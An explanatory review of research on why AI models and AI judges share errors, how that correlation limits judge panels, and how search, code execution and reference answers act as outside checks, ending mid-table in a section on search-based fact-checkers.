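# Search, code execution and experiment as checks on errors that AI models share

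## Why AI models share mistakes, and how shared mistakes are measured

A large language model produces text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Developers train it in stages. The first and largest is *pretraining*, in which the model learns to predict text from a very large collection, the *corpus*. Later stages, together called *post-training*, teach it to follow instructions and give the kind of answers that people rate highly.

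Developers and researchers also use models as *judges* of other models. A judge decides whether an answer is correct or picks the better of two answers. People use judges to grade benchmark answers, filter training data, supply reward signals for post-training and monitor deployed systems, mostly because judges are fast and cost much less than human reviewers.

A model that judges another model's answers is useful only if it tends to be right where the other model is wrong. When both make the same mistake on the same item, a *shared error*, the judge approves the answer and nobody looks at it again. Studies since 2025 have found many more shared errors than chance would produce, including between models from competing companies. These findings have led to interest in *outside checks*, whose results depend on a document, a program's output or a measurement rather than on the models' trained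 knowledge.

### Overlapping corpora and other causes

The nonprofit Common Crawl archives a large part of the public web. *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026) describes this archive of over 300 billion pages as a foundation for training most language models. GPT, Llama, PaLM, Jamba and Phi all learned from parts of it, according to *Exploring Causes of Representational Similarity in Machine Learning Models* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2025). Each developer filters the crawl differently, but a lot of the same text remains. *Mix, MinHash, and Match* (Alrashed and Orabona, 2025) compared Arabic web corpora published by separate teams and found that more than 40% of the tokens (the word fragments that models process) were duplicates between sources. The usual filters remove short pages, repetitive text, boilerplate and the wrong script, but they don't test whether a page is true,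 so a fluent page with a false claim can end up in every corpus.

It also matters whether the false answers are consistent with each other. *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training* (2026) describes very small models trained on problems where half the answers were false. When all the false answers followed one wrong rule, the models preferred the true answer in only 47% of comparisons, which is about chance. With two competing wrong rules, the figure was 79%. The models had not become more truthful overall, because the total probability on true answers stayed near 48%, but the two wrong rules now split the probability on false answers. These are toy models and the percentages won't carry over to large ones, but the result suggests why a popular misconception, which many people repeat in the same form, is more dangerous than scattered errors.

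Li and colleagues tested the effect of data overlap by training pairs of small image classifiers and small language models on datasets that shared a chosen fraction of their contents, from none to all. The models' internal representations mostly grew more alike as the fraction rose. But representations also grew more alike when two models saw identical images and only their labelling tasks became more similar. Chatbots from different companies learn very similar tasks, so overlapping data can't be the only cause of their similarity. An important limitation is that the experiment measured internal similarity, not shared mistakes.

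Other possible causes are model family (a shared developer, architecture or set of base weights), post-training, and the questions used, since a hard or ambiguous question may mislead every model. Studies so far do not fully separate these causes. For instance, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, and offers training data, human-feedback training and architecture as possible explanations. Part of that correlation comes from how error is measured. Every forecaster's error is calculated from the same outcome, so two excellent forecasters who both say 70% will both be too high whenever the event doesn't happen.

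### The arithmetic of false agreement

Consider only claims that are false. Let p₁ be the share of them that the first model accepts and p₂ the share that the second accepts. The *error correlation*, ρ, describes how much more often the two err together than chance would give: 0 means independent errors, and values towards 1 mean the same errors. *False agreement*, FA, is the share of false claims that both models accept. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write it as

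FA = p₁·p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁))·√(p₂(1−p₂))

The formula is the definition of correlation, rearranged. The covariance of two yes-or-no errors is the chance that both occur minus the product p₁·p₂. Correlation is this covariance divided by the product of the two standard deviations, which are the square roots above.

Suppose each model accepts 10% of false claims and ρ is 0.4. The first term is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. Each square root is 0.3, so the second term is 0.4 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.036. False agreement is therefore 4.6%, compared with 1% if the errors were independent. This means the second model accepts 46% of the false claims that the first model accepts, rather than 10%.

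For a panel of n judges, researchers borrow a formula from survey sampling that gives the *effective number of votes*:

n / (1 + (n−1)ρ)

Here ρ is the average correlation over all pairs of judges. If the errors are independent, the result is n. As n grows at a fixed positive ρ, the result approaches 1/ρ, so at ρ = 0.4 a panel of any size is worth at most 2.5 independent votes. The result measures how much statistical information the votes carry, and it can be a very poor guide to how often the majority will be right.

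### Better models, more similar mistakes

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same wrong option on questions that both get wrong. It leaves out questions that either model got right, because two good models will agree on right answers anyway. The main data come from two public leaderboards. The one on Hugging Face, a site that hosts open models, covers 349 models answering 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and HELM, a Stanford benchmark, covers 71 models answering 14,042. Pairs of models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on HELM, where random choice would give 33%, and 42% of the time on Hugging Face, where random choice would give about 13%.

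A regression then related this agreement to what the two models had in common. On Hugging Face, coming from the same company added 6.6 percentage points to agreement, and sharing a base architecture added 7.6. On HELM, coming from the same company added only 2.2 points. Each standard deviation of accuracy in either model added about 5.5 points there, and agreement rose further when both were accurate. So accurate models tend to choose the same wrong answers even when they come from different companies. The regression explained 34% of the variation in agreement on one leaderboard and 61% on the other.

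Kim and colleagues also used one model's answers as the answer key, as happens when a judge has no key. The judge marked every wrong answer that matched its own as correct. It therefore overrated models weaker than itself, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar result with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading because two independent models with 90% accuracy will both be right on 81% of questions. The paper's metric takes the observed agreement, subtracts the agreement expected from independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the largest possible excess. It also uses the probability each model assigns to each option, so two different wrong answers don't count as agreement. The team sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy,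 compared each with models from other developers in its band, and found that similarity rose with accuracy.

They then had nine AI judges mark free-text answers from 39 models without an answer key. Judges gave higher marks to models that were more like them, and this link weakened but remained after the team controlled for accuracy. One judge, Qwen2.5-72B, marked 71% of Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although Qwen2.5-7B had scored 41% on the multiple-choice version of the test and Llama-3.1-70B had scored 51%.

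Goel and colleagues found that models were only slightly more similar on harder questions, and that this trend was stronger among instruction-tuned models. This is some evidence that post-training contributes to the similarity, but they left the question of its cause open.

### What a panel of judges is worth

If one judge shares the first model's mistakes, one possible remedy is to ask several. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested a panel of nine models from seven families, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In each of the main task's 1,000 items, the judges had to say whether a premise implied a hypothesis, contradicted it or did neither. The reference answer was the majority label from 100 human annotators.

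The mean correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which makes the nine judges equivalent to 2.18 independent ones. Majority voting was right on 72.0% of items, and the best single judge was right on 71.8%. In a simulation with the same error rates but independent votes, majority voting was right on about 94%. All nine judges were wrong on 51 items, but fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When the judges were unanimous, they were wrong 9.1% of the time.

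Some of these errors may be reasonable readings of ambiguous sentences, since the majority of annotators can be wrong. But Kohli found that the panel was still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 items where at least 80% of annotators agreed. Differences in item difficulty explained 7% of the shortfall in accuracy on the main task, or about 14% when the items were divided more finely. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the correlation slightly, to 0.46. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per item were worth 4.0 to 5.8 votes across three datasets, so people also share errors, but less than the judges do.

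Newer models also share mistakes. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 the same 400 pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark for judges. Each judge picked the better answer 91–93% of the time, but their errors had a correlation of 0.56, and they made the same error 7.7 times as often as they would if their errors were independent.

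When judges make so few errors, wrong labels in the benchmark matter more, because accurate judges will all be marked wrong on the same mislabeled items. If 2% of the labels were wrong and each judge had an 8% error rate, the judges' errors would have a correlation of about 0.23 even if their real mistakes were independent. That is well short of 0.56, but it means that part of the 0.56 may come from wrong labels rather than shared misconceptions.

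Hossain and colleagues also tried to rule out possible causes. Neither shared prompt style nor shared model family consistently explained the correlation among smaller open-weight judges (models whose weights anyone can download). Adjusting for item difficulty left the correlation among frontier models almost unchanged on RewardBench. A short round of reinforcement learning on three small models lowered the correlation slightly. These results do not identify the cause. The most informative test would be to vary the pretraining corpus of a large model, which the study did not do.

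Models with different designs can also make the same errors. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared ordinary language-model judges with Jev, a classifier-like model that gives a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. On the items where Jev was most confidently wrong, 96.0% of the other judges' verdicts matched its answer, compared with the 50.3% expected if errors were independent.

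One study of panels is more encouraging. *SynthAVE* (Scarinci, Negri and colleagues, 2026) used seven models with three prompts each to check whether product descriptions supported stated attributes such as colour. By the formula, the 21 judges were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes, much like Kohli's nine. Yet the majority did better than every single judge, and an expert who audited 100 unanimous verdicts overturned none. The task was easier in one important respect, because the judges were given the text needed to settle each question.

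| Panel | Judges | Mean ρ | Effective votes | Majority correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli, premise and hypothesis | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 | 72.0% |
| Kohli, RewardBench | 9 | 0.44 | 2.0 | 92.7% |
| Hossain and colleagues, small open-weight models | 5 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| Hossain and colleagues, GPT, Claude and Grok | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Hossain and colleagues, six frontier and five small models | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5% |
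| Scarinci and colleagues, product attributes | 21 | 0.36 | 2.6 | 95.0% |

The three middle panels judged the same 400 pairs. Adding weak judges to strong ones increased independence a lot, but the larger panel was still slightly less accurate than the three frontier models alone.

### Why a different family barely helps

The same trade-off appears with just two models. Gorbett and colleagues tested 15 open-weight models from five families, with 1.7 billion to 405 billion parameters, on five datasets of true and false claims. That gave 498 combinations of model pair and dataset. They read each model's verdict both from the probability it gave to the word "Yes" and from a *probe*, a simple classifier fitted to the model's internal activations. Their comparison of families uses the probes, so it may not hold exactly for written answers.

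With one type of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With a second type, the correlation fell from 0.42 to 0.35, while false agreement rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

The formula shows how this can happen. Correlation affects only the second term, and the first, p₁·p₂, made up about half of false agreement. If two models each accept 20% of false claims, their false agreement is 9.8% at ρ = 0.36 and 8.2% at ρ = 0.26. But if the partner from the other family is a little less accurate and accepts 25%, false agreement at ρ = 0.26 rises to 9.5%, and almost all the benefit of the lower correlation is lost.

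Something like this did affect the raw averages. Two of the five families contained only one model each, so those models appeared only in cross-family pairs, and they were less accurate than average. When Gorbett and colleagues excluded them, the gain was still about one percentage point with the first probe and zero with the second, while individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%. A second model's accuracy and its overlap with the first are therefore a better basis for choosing it than who made it.

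### Errors that pass a consistency check

Measuring false agreement requires knowing which claims are false, which is usually what the judge was supposed to find out. Gorbett and colleagues therefore used contradictions to find shared errors without an answer key. They paired each claim with its opposite, for example "Sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" with "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-two". A model that accepts both claims must be wrong about one of them, so two models that each accept both claims share an error.

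The check misses a model that accepts the false claim and rejects the true one, because its answers are consistent even though both are wrong. Suppose two models judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false claim in ten of them. If they also both accept the true claim in six of those ten, the check finds six shared errors. It may be unable to distinguish the other four from cases where both models are right.

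The check relies on contradictions, so more consistent answers can make the remaining errors harder to find. Written verdicts leaned towards "Yes", which produces many contradictions. After the team corrected for this, the check caught 30–78% of false agreements in written verdicts, depending on the dataset. The range was 5–77% for the probes, which rarely contradicted themselves because they had been trained on both claims of each pair.

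The team also trained a detector on the models' activations to pick out likely false agreements. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect ranking, the detector scored 0.82 on familiar data with the first type of probe. On datasets it had not seen, it scored only about 0.65 with either type.

Gorbett and colleagues prove a stricter limit for consistent errors. When two models give the same consistent verdict on a pair of claims, swapping the labels "true" and "false" turns agreement on the truth into a shared error without changing any verdict. No analysis of the verdicts alone can therefore distinguish the two cases, and adding a third model with the same misconception would only increase the apparent support for the error.

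## How outside evidence enters a model's judgment

An outside check can catch shared errors that the models' own verdicts can't reveal. But a model usually handles most of the steps in getting and using the outside evidence, and in those steps it can make the same mistake it would have made without the check.

### Five steps, only one of them outside the model

Suppose an answer states that a certain bridge opened in 1932, and a judge with a search tool has to mark it. The check has five steps:

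1. The judge decides that the date needs checking.
2. It turns the claim into something a tool can process. Here that is a search query, but for other claims it would be a test, a formal statement or the design of an experiment.
3. The outside process runs. A search engine returns pages, an interpreter executes a program, or an instrument takes a reading.
4. The judge reads the result, which may involve choosing pages to open and finding the date in them.
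5. The judge gives its verdict.

Only step 3 happens outside the model. The pages it returns may be wrong, but they don't depend on what the model remembers. Two models with the same misconception can make the same mistake at any of the other four steps, which all rely on the model's memory.

A model that is sure of a false claim has little reason to check it when judging. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (Pathirage and Srijomkwan, 2026) tested five commercial products on 200 questions about news from after their training and 200 about widely known facts. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched on at least 90% of the news questions but only 1% of the questions about widely known facts. Mistral Small searched on 20% of the news questions, although it was right on 38 of the 39 where it did search. Most of the products had an instruction to search only for current or obscure facts, which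 may partly explain these search rates.

The decision to search also depended on wording. More than half of the news questions contained a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent". GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast scored about 0.84 on those questions and about 0.58 on the rest, on a scale from −1 to 1 that rewards searching when it is needed. The benchmark did not include popular misconceptions, but to a model they probably look like familiar facts, which these two products almost never looked up. Calculation has the same problem. *Even GPT-5.2 Can't Count to Five* (2026) points out that a model with a calculator may still work out a small multiplication without it and get it wrong.

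At step 2, a query can favour the answer the model already has. A search for "bridge opened 1932" tends to find pages that mention 1932, whereas a search for the bridge's opening date doesn't favour any year. *Failing to Falsify* (2026) studies this form of confirmation bias, which affects the evidence a model looks for rather than how it interprets evidence it already has.

*Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026) describes an experiment that gave models a wrong hypothesis before they searched a collection with balanced support for the right and wrong answers. Accuracy fell by up to 43.5 percentage points. GPT-5.6 Luna opened contrary evidence less often, mostly because its searches became much less likely to return it. Haiku, GLM-5 and MiniMax mostly failed after opening the pages. The effects were smaller and less consistent when the hypothesis was the model's own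 rather than a user's, so deference to the user may explain some of the loss.

A model may not open a search result even when it contains the answer. In *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?*, Pagadala, Rao and Ganguly (2026) placed a page containing the answer at the top of the first list of results. The two models they tested, Qwen3.5 and Nemotron, opened a decisive source in only 36–46% of runs.

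Models can also misread a correct result. In *Hallucinations on the Board* (Hebbar, Oh and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5.4 judged statements about chess positions with the help of a chess engine and tools that list legal moves. One statement was that White could not prevent a Black knight from reaching the square b4. The tools showed that the knight's move was still legal after several White replies. This supports the statement, but GPT-5.4 took it as counterevidence and rejected the statement.

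The tools still helped overall. On 29 statements that four experienced players had all confidently marked as wrong, GPT-5.4 missed 21% with the tools and 48% without them.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *When Tools Hurt LLM Reasoning*, audited 240 wrong answers that models had reached with Python or Wikipedia. In 34.6% of cases, the model kept its answer even though the tool's evidence contradicted it. In 24.6%, the model treated irrelevant evidence as support, and in 15.0% it misinterpreted correct evidence. In most of the remaining cases, the model took partial evidence at face value or the error had no clear cause.

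At the last step, an earlier answer can outweigh the evidence. Pagadala and colleagues gave four models passages that contained the answer, so they didn't need to search. When the conversation already included the model's own wrong answer, stated confidently, Nemotron's accuracy fell from 73% to 57%. The other three models lost two points or less. When a user insisted on the wrong answer, gpt-oss lost 12.6 points, but it declined to answer more often than it repeated the mistake. Models therefore vary a lot in how well they resist an earlier error, and when a model declines to answer, the user can at least see that something is unresolved.

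### How many shared errors a check removes

Two quantities determine how many shared errors get through a check. The *carry-over rate*, s, is the share of them that the check repeats because it has the same cause. If models have learned a wrong date from many websites and a search returns those websites, the error carries over. The *ordinary miss rate*, e, is the share of the remaining errors that the check misses for unrelated reasons, such as a page that fails to load. The probability that the check misses a shared error is therefore

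m = s + (1−s)e

The remaining false agreement is the original multiplied by m. In the earlier example, two models both accepted 4.6% of false claims. If s = 0 and e = 0.2, then m = 0.2 and 0.92% remains. If s = 0.5 and e is still 0.2, then m = 0.6 and 2.76% remains, three times as much. These values are illustrative, not measured.

m can't fall below s, which limits how much a more reliable tool can help. With s at 0.5, reducing e from 0.2 to zero would still leave 2.3%. Halving s to 0.25 while keeping e at 0.2 would leave 1.84%.

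Estimating s requires false claims with known labels. Hossain and colleagues recommend a small set of trusted examples for finding mistakes that judges share, and a similar set could be used here. A tester would measure how often the check misses claims that both models accept, which gives m, and how often it misses other false claims, which gives e. Rearranging the formula then gives

s = (m−e) / (1−e)

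Shared errors are uncommon, so m is hard to estimate precisely. At a rate of 4.6%, a set of 1,000 false claims contains only 46 shared errors, and if the check misses about 60% of them, the 95% margin of error on m is roughly 14 percentage points either way. The estimate also assumes that shared errors are no harder to check than other errors. If they are harder, that difficulty explains some of the apparent carry-over.

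The formula also shows why the check with the best average record may be the wrong choice. Of the same 1,000 false claims, a web search with s = 0.5 and e = 0.05 misses about 72, and a laboratory test with s = 0 and e = 0.3 misses 300. But both models accept only 46 of the 1,000, and of those 46 the search misses 24 and the laboratory test misses 14. If a claim has to pass both models and the check, the laboratory test leaves fewer errors despite its much worse average.

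### The cost of rejecting true claims

A check can also reject true claims, and when most claims are true, these can outnumber the false claims it removes. Suppose 900 of 1,000 claims are true, and the two models accept all of these along with 4.6% of the 100 false ones. A check with m = 0.2 removes 3.7 false claims on average. If it also rejects 5% of true claims, it removes 45 of those, or about 12 for every false one. At m = 0.6, the ratio is about 24 to one. Whether that is acceptable depends on what happens to rejected claims. Sending a claim to a human reviewer takes some time, but deleting a correct answer may do real harm.

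Zhao and colleagues measured this kind of damage by comparing models' answers with and without tools. They separated the cases in which the model's initial confidence in the right answer exceeded the support they expected from the tool. With their main model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, the answer went from right to wrong after tool use in 15.2% of these cases and 0.5% of the others.

Some decline is expected, because a model that starts out confident in the right answer has more confidence to lose. To allow for this, the team shuffled the changes in confidence among cases. In the strictest shuffle, confidence in the right answer dropped below one half in 10.2% of cases, compared with 15.3% in the real data. So tool use did some harm beyond this effect.

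One proposal is to give more weight to whichever answer the model is more certain of, with or without the tool. This improved accuracy on the benchmarks tested, but it is risky for shared errors because a model can be as certain of a common misconception as of a fact. The rule would then favor the misconception over the evidence against it.

### Kinds of shared error

The carry-over rate depends heavily on the kind of mistake. The six kinds below call for different evidence, and each can recur in a different way.

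| Kind of shared error | Example | Evidence that could correct it | How the error can return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forgotten fact | Models give the wrong year for a minor treaty | The text of the treaty | The query includes the wrong year and finds another treaty |
| Outdated fact | Models name a minister who has left office | A recent official page | The search returns old pages |
| Slip of calculation or logic | Models drop a minus sign | A calculator or proof checker | The model enters the wrong formula |
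| Misread requirement | Models sort a list in the wrong order | Tests based on what the user wanted | A model with the same misreading writes the tests |
| False belief common in the corpus | Models repeat a popular misconception | A curated source or a measurement | The search returns pages that repeat it |
| Belief no one has tested | Models expect an untried material to conduct electricity | An experiment | The design or analysis assumes the expected result |

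Computational tools do not correct every calculation error, although these should be the easiest errors to correct because a calculator's arithmetic is unaffected by the misconceptions that models share. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (2025) reports that such tools resolved 58% of the calculation errors that models made when predicting a program's output.

Tools may also shift errors to other parts of the work. According to *From Proof to Program* (2025), models with a code interpreter made fewer arithmetic and algebra errors but more logic errors and unjustified assumptions. GPT-5 rated the errors in that comparison, so the result depends on a model's judgment.

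Some judgments are not in the table because no tool can settle them. A search can show what a policy costs, but not whether the benefits are worth the cost. Nor can a tool settle whether an apology is sincere enough or a joke is in good taste. Many real questions combine facts with this kind of judgment, and an outside check can settle only the factual part. For example, Hebbar and colleagues left purely strategic remarks out of their accuracy score for chess commentary and used expert annotations to judge whether a commentary covered the important ideas.

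### A judge with search and code tools

*Can External Validation Tools Improve Annotation Quality for LLM-as-a-Judge?* (Findeis, Weers and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that follows all five steps. The system receives two answers to the same prompt and has to pick the better one.

A language model first reads each answer and responds to short questions about it, such as whether the text might benefit from running code. Its responses determine which of three tools the system uses:

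- **Search.** A model splits the answer into individual facts and rewrites each so that it makes sense alone. It then runs up to three web searches per fact by default and decides whether the results support it.
- **Code.** OpenAI's code interpreter runs the program and can write its own tests. Only its final conclusion goes forward.
- **Maths.** The same interpreter receives instructions to check the arithmetic. The team made this a separate tool because the general code tool had worked poorly on maths in early trials.

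A model then reads the original prompt, both answers and all the tool results, and chooses an answer. If no tool seems useful for either answer, the system uses an ordinary judge without tools instead. If a tool seems useful for only one answer, the system chooses at random between the ordinary judge and the full process.

Only the search engine and the code interpreter are outside the model. A model chooses the tool, writes the queries and tests, interprets the results and makes the final decision. After the search tool retrieves pages, a model decides whether they support each fact, then weighs the facts together. The tool has no separate way to tell whether a page is reliable.

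For factual answers, the team took 100 pairs of long responses and inserted one to three errors, such as wrong names or dates, into one response of each pair. For programming, they paired correct solutions to 310 competition problems with failed solutions by GPT-4. For maths, they used two sets of pairs, each pair containing a correct solution and a wrong one. The results below are the share of pairs in which the judge chose the correct answer. Guessing would give 50%.

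| Task and judge | Without tools | With tools |
|---|---|---|
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 63% | 81% |
| Long factual answers, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 78% | 80% |
| Competition programming, GPT-3.5 Turbo | 31% | 71% |
| Competition programming, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 38% | 72% |
| RewardMATH, GPT-4o with a simple prompt | 75% | 93% |
| RewardMATH, GPT-4o with a detailed prompt | 88% | 93% |

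Under the detailed prompt, the judge had to write its own answer before comparing the two responses. For factual answers, this gave most of the benefit of the tools without any searches. Comparing a tool-using judge with a poorly prompted one can therefore make the tools look much more valuable than they are.

The benefit is clearer in programming. Every judge without tools did worse than guessing, because the judges tended to prefer GPT-4's failed programs to correct ones. Findeis and colleagues suggest that the judges may have favoured text that resembled their own. Running the programs largely corrected this preference, and the gain was also large with the detailed prompt.

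The second maths set comes closest to testing shared error directly. It contains 116 school-level problems that GPT-4o had failed to solve, and the wrong answer in each pair came from GPT-4o. With tools, the judges chose correctly only about 56% of the time, and GPT-4o with the detailed prompt did better without tools. One likely explanation, which the study did not test, is that GPT-4o misunderstood the problems. A code interpreter can do the arithmetic correctly and still confirm a wrong answer if the model gives it the wrong equation.

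Tools also lowered performance on easy programming problems by up to nine percentage points. Without tools, the GPT-4-type judges already chose correctly on more than 97% of those pairs, so tools could fix few errors but could overturn many correct verdicts.

The fallback limited the loss of accuracy on general tasks. On a mix of chat and safety questions, the system returned to the ordinary judge 73.9% of the time, and accuracy fell by no more than about two points. The team inspected 30 failures from this set where the system had used a tool. In nine, it had picked the wrong tool. For example, when a prompt asked for something dangerous and the better response was a refusal, the system sometimes fact-checked both responses and chose the more accurate one. In 18 of the 30, the judge was wrong both with and without tools.

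The team also gave GPT-4o search and a code interpreter without the surrounding procedure. The model did no better than it had without tools, and it often failed to give its verdict in the required format. Newer models may need less guidance, but the result shows that a model with access to tools may not use them effectively.

The study measured how often the judge was right overall. It did not separate errors that several models shared from errors that only one made, so none of these figures is an estimate of s.

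### Grading questions the judge cannot answer

Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Labels*, studied a simpler form of outside evidence, a reference answer written by a person. The judge only has to read the reference and give a verdict, without deciding whether or how to search for evidence.

The researchers collected 1,200 responses by six models to 200 questions in maths, reasoning, business and finance. Three analysts used human-written solutions to mark each response correct or incorrect, and the researchers dropped the 13% of cases without a clear consensus. Five of the models then acted as judges under three conditions: with no reference answer, with their own answer as the reference, and with the human-written solution.

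The important comparison is between questions that the judge had itself answered correctly and questions it had got wrong. The study measures agreement with the analysts by Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. When GPT-4o chose between a correct and an incorrect response, its scores were:

| Reference given to GPT-4o | Questions it had answered correctly | Questions it had answered wrongly |
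|---|---|---|
| None | 0.51 | 0.28 |
| Its own answer | 0.78 | 0.14 |
| Human-written answer | 0.86 | 0.80 |

GPT-4o's own answers were of little use as references on the questions it had got wrong, and may have made its judgments worse. Agreement fell from 0.28 to 0.14, which is within the margin of error, but it fell for all five judges. The human-written reference raised agreement to 0.80, nearly as high as on the questions GPT-4o could answer. An average over all questions hides this pattern, especially for a strong judge that answers most of them correctly.

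Krumdick and colleagues also found that a good reference can matter more than a strong judge. When marking single responses, the small model Qwen 2.5 7B scored 0.63 with human references, while GPT-4o scored 0.52 with references it wrote itself. But when the judges chose between two responses, GPT-4o did better, scoring 0.64 to the smaller model's 0.56.

The reference had to be correct, but a person did not have to write it. On questions GPT-4o had answered correctly, its own human-verified answers worked about as well as references written by people. Using them saves writing time, but people still have to verify them, so outside evidence is still needed.

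A judge can still disregard a correct reference that conflicts with what it learned in training. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) tested this by replacing reference answers with wrong ones and telling judges to grade by the reference. On a set of science questions, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8% when the replacement was a random answer of the same type, and by 22 points when it was a plausible one. A more direct instruction to follow the reference reduced the 49-point drop to 34 points, but asking GPT-4o to reason step by step increased it to 66 points.

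GPT-5 never lost more than three points in these tests, so the problem is not universal. The test is also somewhat artificial because it uses false references, and outside an experiment it can be sensible to doubt an absurd one. But the same behaviour would lead a judge to reject a true reference that contradicted a misconception. When a judge's own answer differed from the original reference, the team also tried replacing the reference with that answer, and the loss of accuracy almost disappeared. This suggests that the judges could follow the grading procedure and failed mainly when the reference conflicted with what they had learned.

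A judge that follows its reference faithfully will also follow a wrong one. Krumdick and colleagues found errors or inconsistencies in 15 of 40 GPT-4-written references in MT-Bench, a widely used benchmark. When they deliberately gave judges wrong references on questions that GPT-4o could answer, agreement with the analysts was 0.21, compared with 0.46 when the judges had no reference.

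## Checking factual claims by search

A judge with a correct reference answer can grade answers to questions it would get wrong itself, but someone has to supply the reference. A search-based fact-checker looks for one on the web or in a document collection. It uses *retrieval*, which means finding documents and adding them to a model's input before the model answers or judges. *Towards Comprehensive Stage-wise Benchmarking of Large Language Models in Fact-Checking* (2026) describes three stages: extracting claims, retrieving evidence and reaching a verdict.

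SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, is an early and widely used fact checker for long answers, and later systems mostly vary its steps. Wei, Yang and colleagues presented it in *Long-form factuality in large language models* (2024).

### From an answer to a score

Suppose a model writes: "The Forth Bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth in Scotland. It opened in 1892 and has two tracks." The bridge opened in 1890, but the rest of the answer is right.

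The checker first splits the answer into claims that each contain one piece of information. The three claims in this answer are that the bridge carries trains across the Firth of Forth, that it opened in 1892, and that it has two tracks. A judge reading the whole answer at once might approve it because most of it is right.

The checker then makes each claim self-contained. Nobody can look up "It opened in 1892" without knowing what "it" is, so a model rewrites the claim as "The Forth Bridge in Scotland opened in 1892". An older method, FActScore, left out this step and compared each claim with a single Wikipedia page. *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025) shows how this method can fail. A biography of the actor Lanny Flaherty stated that Taylor Hackford directed *The Devil's Advocate*. This is true, but Flaherty's own page doesn't support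 it, so FActScore marked it as unsupported.

SAFE also drops claims that are irrelevant to the question. For each remaining claim, a model writes a query, such as "Forth Bridge opening date", and sends it to Google. By default, SAFE does this five times per claim.

Google ranks the pages it returns, but a checker with its own document collection must rank passages itself. *Sparse* retrieval scores passages by the words they share with the query, and *dense* retrieval compares numerical representations of their meaning. *Where Do Fact-Checking Errors Arise?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) combines both rankings. Another model, the reranker, then scores up to 40 passages against the claim, and the judge reads at most eight.

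For the bridge, the results might include a history of the railway bridge that gives the date as 1890 and a page about the neighbouring Forth Road Bridge, which opened in 1964. The judge has to distinguish the two bridges. If it does, it compares the claimed date of 1892 with 1890 and labels the claim "not supported".

Some checkers give the same label to claims that the evidence contradicts and claims on which they found nothing. Pavlíček's team uses four labels: supported, refuted, not enough information, and conflicting evidence. These let a user tell whether a date is wrong or the search failed to find enough evidence to check it.

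The last step combines the labels into a score, usually *factual precision*, the share of claims with support. The bridge answer scores two thirds. In a long answer, this score can hide a serious error. The GPT-4o biographies that Zhao, Liu and colleagues studied contained about 60 facts each, so a biography whose only error was a false date would still score about 98%.

A stricter rule would reject any answer with an unsupported claim, but then the checker's own mistakes add up. If the checker independently rejects 2% of true claims, an entirely correct answer with 60 claims passes only about 30% of the time (0.98⁶⁰). For long answers, reporting which claims failed is therefore more useful than giving one verdict.

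Zhao, Liu and colleagues compared three checkers with the majority view of three human annotators on 786 facts from biographies. FActScore agreed with the annotators on 70.0% of them and SAFE on 84.5%. The team's own method, BAFE, agreed on 89.3%. It checks Wikipedia first and sends a single query to Google only if Wikipedia doesn't support the claim.

SAFE's extra searches often returned duplicates, and Google's short excerpts sometimes lacked the context needed to judge a claim. SAFE took about 28 minutes and cost $0.49 per response.

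### Searching again after reading the results

Repeated searches might be more useful if each one depended on what the last one found. In *TALE*, Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2025) built a judge that searches this way. Their later paper, *SAGE* (2026), describes nearly the same method and repeats the main agreement figures, so it does not independently confirm them.

The system checks short answers whole. Suppose the question is when the Forth Bridge opened and the answer is 1892:

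1. A model writes a query from the question alone, without seeing the answer.
2. A search engine returns three short excerpts, and the model summarises them.
3. The model compares the summary with the answer and notes what is missing. It might observe that one source gives 1964 but seems to describe a road bridge.
4. It writes a new query to fill the gap, such as one that names the railway bridge.
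5. After three rounds, it reads the full record of queries, summaries and notes, then returns "true" or "false" with a reason.

Keeping the answer out of the first query prevents a false date from biasing the search. But the model may still put its own belief into the query. In SAGE's instructions, the sample query for a question about the year of the Apollo 11 landing already contains "1969".

Badshah and colleagues used 300 questions from each of five datasets. Three graduate researchers marked the answers for two of the datasets: AmbigQA, whose questions often have several readings, and HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from more than one source. The table gives Cohen's kappa for the agreement between GPT-4o-mini's verdicts on its own answers and the researchers' majority verdict.

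| Evidence available to the judge | AmbigQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.38 | 0.38 |
| One search, excerpts only | 0.65 | 0.58 |
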